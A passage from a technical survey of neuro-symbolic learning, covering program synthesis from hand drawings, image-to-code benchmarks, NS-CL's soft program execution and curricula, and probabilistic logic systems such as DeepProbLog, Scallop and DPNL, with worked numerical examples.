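The direct network in the last row tests whether the split is worth having. Its median of 63 seconds covers only the few drawings it solved, and its failure rate is 94% in the paper's table but 96% in a figure caption. Ellis and colleagues gave it favourable conditions. It trained on ten million synthetic programs, took clean renderings as input instead of pen drawings, and could sample programs for an hour per drawing. It still managed little beyond programs of a few lines. This is strong evidence in favour of the split for networks of that size and period.

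### How the program corrects a misread drawing

So far information has flowed one way, from the picture to the list to the program. But a strange program can also be a sign that the list is wrong. People usually draw boxes in line with each other, and aligned boxes have short programs. Ellis and colleagues therefore found programs for the ten most likely readings of each drawing and chose the reading S with the highest value of

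L(I | render(S)) × P(S | I) × P(program(S))

The three factors are the fit to the image, the network's probability for the list, and the prior probability of the program. The prior was learned from drawings with known lists, using features such as the program's length and number of loops. In the example below, exp(−cost) stands in for the learned prior, and all the other numbers are invented. Someone has drawn four boxes in a row, and the last one came out slightly high.

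| | Reading A: last box one grid step higher | Reading B: all boxes level |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the image | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Network probability | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Cheapest program | loop of three, plus one box (cost 3) | loop of four (cost 2) |
| exp(−cost) | 0.050 | 0.135 |
| Product of all three | 0.0075 | 0.0108 |

Without the program, reading A scores 0.15 and reading B 0.08. Including the program puts B ahead, and the drawing comes out straight. The logic solver of Eiter and colleagues can reject a perceived reading only when it leaves the question without an answer, whereas here any loss of regularity counts against a reading.

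The gain on the real drawings was modest, from 63% exactly right to 67%. Accuracy could not have gone above 70%, because the candidates for the other drawings didn't include the correct list. The prior also introduced some errors, as expected, since it can't distinguish a slip of the pen from a box that someone meant to draw higher.

### What the program is good for afterwards

The program makes the drawing easy to extend. Raising both loop limits in the grid example from 3 to 4 gives 25 correctly spaced boxes instead of 16. The plain list has no such number to change. Ellis and colleagues show several drawings extended this way, but they don't report how often the continuation is what a person would want. They also used the programs to measure similarity between drawings. Two drawings count as similar if both contain, say, a loop and a reflection, even if they share no shapes in the same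 places.

In *Learning abstract structure for drawing by efficient motor program induction*, Tian, Kryven and colleagues (2020) tested whether people also think of drawings as short programs. About a hundred people copied invented "alien letters" on touchscreens. One group practised on letters with vertical groupings and the other on letters with horizontal ones, and then both copied the same test letters. Some people in the first group, but nobody in the second, drew a vertical line and then immediately drew shapes on it, like food on a skewer.

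Tian and colleagues gave the same practice letters to a program-learning system that prefers short descriptions and saves reusable routines. The version that had practised on one group's letters predicted that group's stroke order better than the other version did. The system learned its routines from the practice letters, whereas Ellis and colleagues fixed their DSL in advance. It matched people's drawing better when it took account of both program length and how far the hand has to move.

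### Writing the code in one pass

The direct network failed, but multimodal models, which take in both images and text, now write drawing code straight from a picture. An early example was *DeTikZify* (2024), a network trained to write TikZ, LaTeX's main drawing language, from figures and sketches. Its data included 549 pairs of a real figure and a person's sketch of it.

Recent benchmarks for turning images into code use both sketches and finished pictures. For *VectorGym*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid annotators to sketch existing SVG images, a scalable format that web browsers display, and asked models to write the SVG code from the sketches. *WebMMU* (2025) has 436 hand-drawn wireframes and digital mock-ups of real web pages. The other three use finished pictures. *Diagram-MMU* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 3,744 scientific diagrams, *Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang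 and Dhingra, 2026) has 539 images ranging from charts to chemical structures, and *HistGramBench* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2026) has 2,507 diagrams from mathematical works printed between 1551 and 1933.

| Benchmark | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| *VectorGym* | sketch to SVG | Gemini 3 Pro: 72 out of 100 from an AI judge |
| *WebMMU* | page mock-up to HTML | o1 and Claude 3.5: about 4 out of 5 on simple layouts |
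| *Diagram-MMU* | diagram to TikZ | Kimi K2.5: 57% on matching objects |
| *Vision2Code* | image to Python plotting code | GPT-5.4: 4.12 out of 5 |
| *HistGramBench* | old printed diagram to TikZ | best of six low-cost models: 59% of the facts in the figure |

In all of these, the model writes the code in one pass, without first listing the objects or checking the result afterward. There are newer models than most of those in the table, and they would probably score higher. The scores are on different scales, so they can't be ranked against each other.

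Models often put objects in the wrong place. On the diagrams of Bo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus scored between 62 and 71 for getting the types, text and colours of objects right, but only 8 and 9 for positioning them correctly. In *WebMMU*, models that did well on simple pages failed on layouts with boxes nested inside boxes. Models in *VectorGym* did far better when working from words than from sketches, with top judge scores of 93 and 72 respectively.

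Between 27% and 49% of the models' answers in *HistGramBench* produced no picture, which accounts for most of the score they lost. The older system's DSL largely prevents this, because every program the solver returns is valid.

Such code is hard to score, a problem Ellis and colleagues also met with pixel distance. Two renderings of the same diagram can differ in size, position and line width, and a wrong diagram can look nearly right. The overall sketch score in *VectorGym* averages the judge's mark with three measures of visual similarity, and one weak model got 56 out of 100 overall with a judge's mark of 13. Tran and colleagues avoid the problem by checking facts about the model's own drawing, such as whether the point labelled C lies on the circle, regardless of where the model placed them.

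### Does a list of parts still help?

If a large model can write the code directly, the intermediate list may no longer be worth producing. Möltner, Manzl and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of this in *Perception Before Simulation*, asking models to turn engineering sketches of springs, pendulums and beams into simulation code. The 115 tasks were made from 23 kinds of mechanical system. An answer counted as correct only if the code ran and had the right structure, values and motion.

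Their two-stage method resembles the older split. A vision model first identifies which of eleven kinds of element appear in the sketch. Each kind comes with a note on how engineers draw it, such as a zigzag line for a spring. The model then writes a structured description of the system, and a separate language model writes the code without seeing the sketch. The table gives the average success over twelve open-weight models, except in the first row, which involves only the code-writing model.

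| Input | How the code is written | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text description | by the code-writing model | 94.8% |
| Sketch | directly by the vision model | 23.9% |
| Sketch | through the intermediate description | 48.0% |
| Sketch and text | directly by the vision model | 70.2% |
| Sketch and text | through the intermediate description | 78.2% |

The intermediate description doubled the success rate when the sketch was the only input. Most of the remaining errors came from reading the sketch. The system chose the right simulation components in 98% of runs, but it got the structure right in only 68%, and both the structure and all the values right in 48%. On three small sets of real drawings, each by a different person, the two-stage method solved 8, 6 and 7 of the 8 systems, while the direct method solved 2 of 8 each time. One of these sets had been used in developing the method, and the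 other two copied that set's layouts.

The intermediate description affected weak and strong models very differently. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, went from 6% to 57%, but Gemma 4 31B, the best of the twelve at writing code directly, fell from 75% to 67%. Claude Opus 5, which is stronger than any of the twelve, solved 79% from the sketch alone and 100% from the text. Möltner and colleagues did not try it with the intermediate description, so we can't tell from this study whether the description would help or hurt a model that strong.

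Part of the gain for small models also comes from better code-writing. Even with the text description available, Qwen3-VL-8B did much better when the separate model wrote the code (93% against 69%). The description can be plain prose, which did as well as a strict data format for two of the twelve models and better for the other ten. But removing the checklist of elements lowered success for most models.

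Bo and colleagues found almost no benefit from a similar step. When they told six models to identify the objects in a diagram before writing code, scores changed by between −1.5 and +1.4 points. Qwen3-VL-8B was one of the six, so the strength of the model can't explain the difference from the engineering sketches. The difference probably comes from the checklist. In the engineering test, the model picks from a short list of options that fit the domain, much like a DSL, while in the diagram test it has to list whatever it finds. Even giving the models the objects raised their scores by at most 2.9 points and lowered two of them, which suggests that writing code that places the objects well is difficult in itself.

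### Rendering the result and looking again

The older system's other idea, comparing the rendering with the target, is now common in work on web pages. *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (2026) describes a loop in which a model writes code for a screenshot and a browser renders it. The model then lists the visible mismatches, selects the most important one, such as a cookie pop-up of the wrong size, and revises the code to fix it. Keeping a history of the selected mismatches reduces repeated edits in later rounds. In *Learning Only with Images* (2025), the model has a tool that renders its HTML and describes how the result differs from the target page.

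*See it. Say it. Sorted* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2025) turns hand-drawn flowcharts into SVG code using a loop that loosely resembles Sequential Monte Carlo. One model criticises the current diagram, several others propose changes to its code, and a judge model keeps the best candidate. In a test on only ten sketches, the system reproduced layouts more faithfully than the image generators of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

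In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, Sansford (2026) measured the gain from a loop on a larger set of tasks. A vision model criticised each rendered page, and performance rose by up to 17.8% over three rounds. But the pages came from users' written requests, so the critic had no target picture to compare them with.

A system can also use the comparison in training. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B by having it write eight versions of each answer. For the drawing tasks, they rendered each version and based its reward on how similar the result was to the correct image. The learning rule descends from REINFORCE, so the renderer needs no gradient, and the average reward of the eight versions serves as the baseline. The judge's score for sketches rose from 33 to 46, compared with 40 for a model from the same family with about thirty times as many parameters.

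*LiveWorkspace* (2026) combines the loop with an explicit description. Its agent turns screenshots into web pages and keeps a structured record of how the page should look. After each run, it recovers a second record, in the same format, of how the page looks now. The agent can then compare the two entry by entry and use links from the entries to the code to find where to make each repair. A user can also edit the target record directly, and the same loop then updates the code to match.

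## Can the perception be learned from answers alone?

NS-VQA needed 4,000 fully labelled images because its executor passes no gradient back to the vision networks. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced NS-CL, whose executor does pass gradients back. NS-CL trains on pictures, questions and answers, without labels for which objects are red or which are cubes, and without the correct program for any question.

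NS-CL follows the same overall plan as NS-VQA, with an object detector, ResNet-34, a question parser and an executor. But it keeps each object as a list of numbers from ResNet-34 instead of filling in a table, and it works out whether an object is a cube only when the program contains an operation such as `Filter(Cube)`.

### A concept as a vector

NS-CL has a small network for each attribute (shape, colour, material and size). The shape network, ShapeOf, maps an object's numbers to a vector in a space reserved for shapes. "Cube", "sphere" and "cylinder" are also vectors in that space, and training adjusts them. To judge whether object o is a cube, the system compares the two vectors:

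P(o is a cube) = σ((cos(ShapeOf(o), v_cube) − γ) / τ)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant γ is the similarity at which the probability is one half, and τ sets how steeply the probability rises with similarity. With invented values γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.42 gives a probability of 0.90, and a similarity of 0.12 gives 0.31. The full formula sums the scores for all four attributes, weighting each by how strongly the concept belongs to that attribute, so that "red" counts as a colour.

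Relations work the same way, except that the system compares the vector for "left" with the combined numbers of two objects. To check whether two objects have the same colour, it compares their colour vectors and needs no colour names.

### Running a program on probabilities

Soft execution runs a program on probabilities instead of yes-or-no values, so that gradients of the error can pass back through the program. NS-VQA represents a set of objects as a list of their indices, such as [2, 4], while NS-CL gives every object in the scene a probability of belonging to the set.

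Suppose a picture shows two cubes (objects 1 and 2) with a sphere (object 3) to their right. The question is "How many cubes are left of the sphere?", and the program is `Count(Filter(Cube, Relate(Left, Filter(Sphere, Scene))))`.

| Operation | Rule | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Scene` | 1 for every object | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `Filter(Sphere)` | smaller of the input and P(sphere) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
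| choose one object | rescale so the values add up to 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| `Relate(Left)` | weighted sum of P(left) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| `Filter(Cube)` | smaller of the input and P(cube) | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

`Count` adds up the last row and returns 1.26.

The step that chooses one object corresponds to `unique` in NS-VQA. It turns each object's probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and divides by the total of the odds to give each object a weight. `Relate` then sums over every object that might be the sphere, using these weights. Suppose the weights are 0.98 for object 3 and 0.01 each for objects 1 and 2. If object 1 is left of object 3 with probability 0.95, left of object 2 with probability 0.90 and left of itself with probability 0.05, its value is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.94.

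The cube vector is slightly wrong in this example, because object 2 is a cube but gets only 0.31. An executor that rounded each value to yes or no would return 1 and pass back no gradient, but the soft count changes whenever object 2's value changes.

The other operations work similarly. `Exist` returns the largest probability in the list. To compare two counts, the executor passes their difference through σ, which gives 0.88 for "2 is greater than 1" and 0.12 for "2 is greater than 2". After training, the executor can round everything to yes or no, as NS-VQA does.

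### What a wrong answer changes

The correct answer was 2. For simplicity, take the error to be the squared gap, (2 − 1.26)² ≈ 0.55. (Mao and colleagues use a measure that compares probability distributions.) Its slope with respect to the count is 2 × 0.74 = 1.48, ignoring the sign. For objects 1 and 2, the last `Filter` passed on the cube probability itself, so the count rises one for one with it. The slope of the probability formula is p(1 − p)/τ. The pull on each similarity is therefore:

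- Object 1: 1.48 × (0.90 × 0.10 / 0.1) ≈ 1.3
- Object 2: 1.48 × (0.31 × 0.69 / 0.1) ≈ 3.2

The update turns the cube vector towards both objects' shape vectors, more strongly towards object 2's. It also changes the network's weights so that both shape vectors turn towards the cube vector. If the similarities rise to 0.45 and 0.20, the cube probabilities become 0.92 and 0.50, and the count increases to 1.47.

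The correct answer doesn't show which object the system misjudged. If object 2 had been a cylinder and the correct answer had been 1, the same arithmetic would have pushed the cube vector away from object 2, but also slightly away from object 1, which is a cube. Averaging out such errors takes many questions about many pictures.

Object 3 shows a weakness in taking the smaller of two values. Its 0.05 came from `Relate`, so its cube probability had no effect on the count and gets no correction. *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) describes a later system that multiplies the scores instead, because taking the minimum prevents several concepts from training at once. For an object with 0.6 for "red" and 0.3 for "cube", the minimum is 0.3 and depends only on the cube score, whereas the product is 0.18 and depends on both. Neither rule is exact probability theory, which systems based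 on probabilistic logic try to supply.

### Why the parser still needs REINFORCE

Soft execution makes the answer a smooth function of what the system perceives, but the program itself is still discrete, with either `Filter` or `Relate` at a given point. *A Competence-aware Curriculum for Visual Concepts Learning via Question Answering* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains that drawing one program from the parser's probabilities is a hard selection, so back-propagation can't reach the parser. Mao and colleagues therefore train the parser with REINFORCE, as Yi and colleagues did for NS-VQA. The same question can train the vision networks by back-propagation and the parser by reward.

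Hand-written rules also make the parser's job easier. Before it runs, they replace the words that name concepts with their types, so "the cube right of the red matte object" becomes an object concept, a relation and another object concept. The parser then has to arrange these pieces into a program. Because it never sees the word "red", it can handle a question with a colour word missing from its training data.

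In the third stage of training, Mao and colleagues replace random sampling with an exhaustive search. They freeze the vision networks, run every valid program on the picture, keep the set Q of programs that return the right answer, and train the parser on those. Some of them are spurious programs, meaning wrong programs that happen to return the right answer. For example, "the red thing left of the sphere" and "the red thing left of the cube" can be the same object in one picture. To limit the damage, the loss weights each program by the probability that the parser already gives it:

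ℓ = Σ over p in Q of Pr[p] · (−log Pr[p])

Training treats the first factor as a fixed number. The spurious program drops out of Q for any picture where it gives a wrong answer, so over time the correct program gets more of the updates. This requires pictures varied enough to include such cases.

### Starting with easy questions

At the start of training, neither the vision networks nor the parser works. The parser earns rewards for correct programs only if the vision is right, and the vision gets useful corrections only if the program is right. IEP had a similar problem and solved it with true programs. NS-CL uses a curriculum, a fixed order from easy to hard, with four stages:

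1. Questions about single objects, such as "What is the shape of the red object?"
2. Questions with relations, such as "How many cubes are behind the sphere?"
3. More complex questions, with the vision networks frozen.
4. Joint training of all the parts.

The pictures also get harder, from three objects to ten. Mao and colleagues call the curriculum essential. When they dropped the gradual increase in objects, the vision networks got stuck at about chance accuracy, even on the simplest questions. When they dropped the ordering by program complexity, joint training of the vision networks and the parser did not converge.

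Li and colleagues got a milder result with their own version of the learner.

| Curriculum | Accuracy after 700,000 steps | Steps to converge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1,200,000 |
| Fixed by hand | 95.9% | 800,000 |
| Adaptive | 99.3% | 400,000 |

Without a curriculum, accuracy stayed for hundreds of thousands of steps at about 42.1%, the score from always giving the most common answer to each type of question, but it eventually rose. The parser in this experiment differs from the original one, so the original might never have improved without a curriculum.

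The adaptive curriculum uses a method from the statistics of school exams. It estimates a difficulty b for each concept and the learner's competence θ on it, and takes 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))) as the chance that the learner recognises the concept. Multiplying these chances over the concepts in a question gives the chance of a right answer, and training skips questions that are far too hard or far too easy. By these estimates, colours were the hardest concepts and spatial relations the easiest. The learner needed fewer than 300,000 different questions, about 40% of the training set.

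### Accuracy on CLEVR, and with a tenth of the pictures

Without program annotations, NS-CL scored 98.9% on CLEVR, matching MAC's score and falling just below NS-VQA's 99.8%. It also learned to classify objects by colour, shape, material and size with about 99% accuracy. It was somewhat less accurate on relations such as "left", because CLEVR has no questions that directly test whether one object is left of another.

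The 98.9% result used only 5,000 of CLEVR's 70,000 training images, with 20 questions for each. The next table compares NS-CL with MAC and with TbD, a module network that passes heat maps between its modules and was trained on 700,000 true programs.

| System | All training images | 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| MAC with object features as input | 79.5% | 51.2% |
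| NS-CL | 99.2% | 98.9% |

Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to the division of labour. TbD and MAC must learn to count from examples, whereas in NS-CL a person wrote `Count` as a sum. The third row helps rule out another explanation, that NS-CL does better because it starts from separate objects. MAC did worse when given the same kind of input, although its design may not suit that input.

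The size of NS-CL's lead over MAC depends on how the tenth of the data is chosen. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018), which introduced MAC, reports 85.5% for a random tenth of the questions. Those questions still cover some 45,000 pictures, against 7,000 in a tenth of the pictures, and MAC apparently benefits from the variety. A later review, *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025), gives NS-CL's lead as 14 points, which fits the 85.5% much better than it fits the table above. The lead also shrinks quickly with more data. *What's Left?* (Hsu, Mao and colleagues, 2023) lists MAC at 94.0% with a quarter of the data and 97.4% with half.

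Hsu and colleagues also point out that, besides the program, NS-CL has built-in assumptions that there are four attributes, that each concept belongs to exactly one, and that concepts of the same attribute exclude each other, so a red object can't also be blue. Their system, LEFT, uses soft execution without these assumptions and scored 94.1% with a tenth of the data. That suggests the program accounts for most of NS-CL's lead over MAC and the assumptions for about five points. The comparison is rough, though, because LEFT gets its programs from a large language model and has no parser to train.

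### What people still supplied

NS-CL learned its concepts from answers, but it had a lot of other help:

- **The language.** People wrote the DSL's 13 operations and their soft versions by hand.
- **Boxes.** The object detector trained on 4,000 generated CLEVR images with a box marked around each object.
- **Pretraining.** ResNet-34 had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without this, accuracy on CLEVR fell from 98.9% to 98.2%, with the largest loss on shapes.
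- **Vocabulary.** The rules that mark concept words rely on a known list of them.
- **Extra questions.** In CLEVR's questions, a `Filter` always comes straight after a `Relate`, and this hurt the learning of relations. Mao and colleagues added questions such as "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?"
- **The order of questions.** The curriculum sorts questions by the depth of their programs.

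The sorting qualifies the claim of "no program annotations". The parser never trains on a true program, but putting the questions in order requires knowing roughly how complicated each program is. CLEVR's generated questions come with that information. Questions written by people would need a substitute for it, and one candidate is the adaptive curriculum, which estimates difficulty from the learner's own answers.

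Training on labels doesn't always give higher accuracy. On the Minecraft scenes, NS-CL scored 93.3% and NS-VQA 87.7%, even though NS-VQA trained on labelled objects and programs. Objects in these scenes often hide one another, so the detector's boxes are inaccurate and NS-VQA's training procedure can attach the wrong label to a box. Researchers still use labels, even for CLEVR. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual* (2026) describes an object-based system that competes with end-to-end training when labels are added for 1% to 15% of the concept data.

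If the concepts are separate from the program, they should also work with a different program. Mao and colleagues tested this by freezing the vision networks and writing a new small DSL that checks whether a caption such as "There is a box right of a cylinder" is true of a picture. They then trained only the parser. The system reached 97.0% accuracy, against 68.9% for an ordinary network trained on the captions. The captions all had the same simple form, so parsing them was easy, but the result does show that the concept vectors can be reused.

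### Photographs, 3D scenes, video and robots

Mao and colleagues also tested NS-CL on VQS, a set of questions about ordinary photographs in which people have marked the regions needed for each answer. NS-CL chose the right answer from 18 candidates 44.3% of the time, compared with 43.9% for a simple network that scores each candidate and 46.2% for MAC. It roughly matched these baselines on photographs, without the advantage it had on CLEVR. It also got some answers right by using the wrong object, such as a dish instead of a cake.

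VQS was also a weaker test of learning from answers, because an off-the-shelf grammar parser supplied the programs and the object features came from networks already trained on photographs. According to Li and colleagues, ordinary photographs are difficult for this kind of learner because they involve more than 2,000 visual concepts. Some of these mean nearly the same thing ("huge" and "large"), and others are matters of opinion ("busy" and "calm"), so they don't fit neatly into four attributes with mutually exclusive values.

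The 2025 review describes how researchers have extended the idea to video, 3D scenes, human movement and robots. One system for video also learns how objects move, and can answer questions such as what would happen if someone removed the red block. For 3D scenes, others added relations among three objects, which a phrase like "facing the chair, the lamp on its right" requires. No ready-made detector divides recordings of human movement into actions, so the system has to learn where each action begins and ends as well as what it is. For robots, an action concept such as "put left of" combines a condition that must hold beforehand (the robot is holding the object), a condition that should hold afterwards, and a controller that produces the movement. One group reused the visual concepts such a learner had acquired from pictures and trained only the robot's movements.

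LEFT used the same soft logic on all three tasks it was tested on here, and it outperformed an end-to-end network on two of them. It scored 58.2% against 43.0% on questions about human movement, and 79.3% against 70.8% on a robot packing task. On generated descriptions of objects in 3D rooms, it scored 62.0%, below the best end-to-end network at 67.0%.

In the review, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems depend on a predefined domain-specific language (DSL). A general language such as Python would allow loops and recursion, but the number of possible results would become unmanageable, and gradients could vanish or explode. They also say that designing a curriculum that adapts the way people do is an unsolved problem, and that researchers have mostly built separate systems for pictures, rooms, movement and robots, with little sharing of concepts.

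Ordinary language has been the harder obstacle in 3D. Mo and Liu (2026), in *Distilling Neuro-Symbolic Programs into 3D Multi-modal LLMs*, compared methods on ScanRefer, which tests whether a system can find an object in a scanned room from a person's description. NS3D, the extension of NS-CL to 3D scenes, found 22.4% of the objects, while their own multimodal language model found 58.4%. They attribute the gap to NS3D's need for step-by-step supervision and its closed vocabulary, since a system with a network for "chair" has none for "cozy chair".

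Results on another dataset, Nr3D, support the same conclusion. NS3D scored 52.6% in the comparison by Hsu and colleagues, which kept only descriptions whose concepts also occur in a simpler generated dataset. Mo and Liu, who don't mention such a restriction, report 33.9%. The difference is probably a rough measure of how much accuracy NS3D loses by having a fixed vocabulary.

Mo and Liu's model still learned partly from programs. They turned programs into 144,000 worked examples in plain English, each listing the objects found at every step, and trained the language model to write out its reasoning in the same way. They then trained it on human descriptions, with rewards that depend mainly on how close its final answer is to the right object. Replacing the model's own plans with plans from Claude 4.5 Opus raised accuracy on ScanRefer by 0.2 points, while giving it the true object labels raised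 accuracy by 2.9 points.

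## How can probability or search keep the two parts consistent?

NS-CL takes the smaller of two scores, which is only a rough substitute for probability. Probabilistic logic calculates exactly how likely the program is to return the known answer. Abduction works back from the known answer to intermediate symbols that would explain it, then trains the network on those symbols. Both methods use the program and the answer to work out which symbols the network should have produced.

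### Digit addition as a probabilistic program

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities. In DeepProbLog, a network can supply those probabilities. A program for adding two handwritten digits needs only two lines:

```
nn(reader, [Image], Digit, [0,...,9]) :: shows(Image, Digit).
total(First, Second, Sum) :- shows(First, A), shows(Second, B), Sum is A + B.
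```

The first line is a neural predicate, a logical statement whose probability comes from a network. The network `reader` takes an image and assigns a probability to each of the ten digits. The second line is an ordinary rule that makes Sum the answer if the first image shows A, the second shows B, and A + B = Sum.

To find the probability that two images add up to 8, Manhaeve and colleagues proceed in four steps:

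1. Work backwards from the answer to find every proof of it, here the nine pairs 0 + 8, 1 + 7, and so on up to 8 + 0.
2. Run the network on both images and attach its probabilities to the digits.
3. Combine the proofs into one logical formula and compile it into a form that counts every case exactly once.
4. Turn the compiled formula into an arithmetic circuit, in which "and" becomes multiplication and "or" becomes addition, and evaluate it.

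The third step matters when proofs overlap. In an example from the same work, an alarm rings if there is a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2), and Mary hears it half the time. Adding the probabilities of the two proofs that Mary hears the alarm gives 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, but this double-counts the case where both a burglary and an earthquake occur. The correct figure is 0.14. The proofs of a digit sum never overlap, because each image shows only one digit, so their probabilities can be added.

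Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being an 8, and the second image 0.9 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being a 6. Only four sums are possible, each from one pair of digits. The loss is −ln P, where P is the probability of the observed sum.

| Observed sum | Reading | P | Loss | Push on first image | Push on second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 + 5 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.2 towards 3 | 0.1 towards 5 |
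| 9 | 3 + 6 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.2 towards 3 | 0.9 towards 6 |
| 13 | 8 + 5 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 1.71 | 0.8 towards 8 | 0.1 towards 5 |
| 14 | 8 + 6 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.8 towards 8 | 0.9 towards 6 |

The push is the gradient on the network's score for a digit, before the network converts its scores to probabilities. It equals the digit's probability given the answer minus the network's current probability. If the sum is 13, the first digit must be an 8, so the push is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The second digit must be a 5, to which the network already gave a high probability, so its scores barely change.

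The circuit produces this gradient while it computes P. Each node holds a value and the slopes of that value with respect to the network's outputs. An addition node adds the slopes, and a multiplication node applies the product rule. For the sum 13, P = 0.2 × 0.9, so its slope is 0.9 for "the first digit is 8" and 0.2 for "the second digit is 5". Multiplying by −1/P, the slope of the loss with respect to P, gives −5.0 and −1.1. Ordinary back-propagation then uses these two numbers to compute the gradient for the network's weights.

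When several readings fit the answer, each gets credit in proportion to its probability. For example, two digit images might have a sum of 1. If the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second image 0.2 and 0.6, then 0 + 1 has probability 0.48 and 1 + 0 has 0.02. The total is 0.50, so 0 + 1 gets 96% of the credit. If the sum is 8 instead, an untrained network rates all nine possible pairs about equally, so it learns only that neither digit is a 9. REINFORCE would usually learn nothing from the same example.

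### Accuracy with less data

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a convolutional network that looks at both images and picks one of the 19 possible sums.

| Training pairs | Neural baseline | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

DeepProbLog's lead grows with less data, but with 300 pairs its accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. A newer system, *NeSyCat Torch* (2026), reached 94.2% accuracy with 3,000 pairs, using the same network, batch size and number of passes over the data as DeepProbLog.

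The gap was wider on two-digit numbers. With 1,500 examples, DeepProbLog got 87.2% of the sums right and the baseline 1.3%. A digit reader trained only on single-digit sums scored 93.4% in the two-digit program without further training.

Wrong labels also hurt DeepProbLog less than the baseline. When 60% of the sums were random numbers, DeepProbLog scored 92.9% and the baseline 52.7%. At 80%, DeepProbLog fell to 46.4%, but adding a rule that some labels are random raised its score to 73.2%. The program with this rule also estimated that 80.3% of the labels were random.

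In one variant of the task, the answer was a third image instead of a number, so the examples showed only that the first two digits add up to the third. The network soon classified every digit as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 always satisfies the rule. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of symbols to inputs that still gives the right answers in training. Manhaeve and colleagues added a penalty for assigning the same digit to most images. With a small weight on the penalty, the network still collapsed to 0. With a medium weight it sometimes learned the digits, and with a large weight it always did.

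### Filling the gaps in an unfinished program

DeepProbLog can also learn part of a program. Manhaeve and colleagues borrowed three tasks from the system that fills holes in Forth programs:

- **Addition.** The program works through two numbers from right to left. Given two digits and a carry, small networks must learn which digit to write and what to carry. After training on two-digit numbers, DeepProbLog added 64-digit numbers without error.
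- **Sorting.** The program is bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring items, and a network must learn when to swap them. DeepProbLog sorted lists of 64 numbers perfectly after training on lists of any length from two to six. The Forth system did as well after training on lists of two or three, but with lists of four it got only 21% of the long lists right.
- **Word problems.** Given a short story with three numbers, such as how many books Robert has, networks choose the order of the numbers and the operations to apply. Accuracy was 96.5%, about the same as the Forth system's 96%.

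This is program induction in a limited sense, because a person has already written the algorithm and each gap is a choice among a small number of options. A network fills each gap, so those parts of the finished program aren't readable code.

### The cost of counting every proof

For single-digit sums, finding and compiling the proofs takes about 0.01 seconds per example, and evaluating the network and circuit takes 0.002 seconds. For a simplified poker game, the largest program that Manhaeve and colleagues tried, these steps take 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. The first step is needed only once for each circuit, because training changes only the probabilities. Examples with the same sum can share a circuit, so the single-digit task needs only 19 circuits.

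Reusing circuits doesn't help when a single circuit is too large to build. A pair of N-digit numbers has 10²ᴺ possible readings, and the number of proofs also grows exponentially with N.

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) describes a language based on Datalog, a rule language for databases. To reduce computation, Scallop keeps only the k most probable proofs of each result, and k is 1 by default. In the example with the sum 1, it would keep 0 + 1 and report 0.48 instead of 0.50. The error is much larger early in training. For the sum 8 and an untrained network, Scallop would keep one of nine equally likely pairs and train on that pair alone.

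Li, Huang and Naik show the benefit on a simplified Pac-Man game. A network identifies what is in each cell of a 5 × 5 maze, and a few rules find a path to the goal that avoids the ghosts. This system won 99.4% of test games after 50 training games, while a network trained end to end won 84.9% after 50,000. The comparison is uneven because people gave Scallop the path-finding rules and divided the picture into cells.

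*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing the proofs. It assigns the symbols one at a time and checks after each whether the answer is already certain or already impossible. Suppose the sum is 63 and the method has provisionally read the two numbers' last digits as 8 and 4. The sum would then end in 2, so the method can discard all 100 readings of the tens digits. The search can also stop early and still give a guaranteed range for the probability. If readings with a total probability of 0.60 certainly give the answer and another 0.04 is undecided, the exact probability lies between 0.60 and 0.64. Scallop offers no such guarantee, because its error depends on the probability of the proofs it dropped.

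The table shows the accuracy of several systems trained on sums of two N-digit numbers, all under a similar, short training budget. The average reasoning time per training example is in brackets.

| Method | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91.0% (0.48 s) | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Scallop, best proofs only | 82.6% (0.02 s) | 75.2% (0.95 s) | timed out | timed out |
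| DPNL, exact | 91.0% (0.03 s) | 87.4% (0.48 s) | 83.2% (6.1 s) | timed out |
| DPNL, stopped early | 91.2% (0.006 s) | 86.4% (0.03 s) | 82.7% (0.27 s) | 72.3% (1.9 s) |
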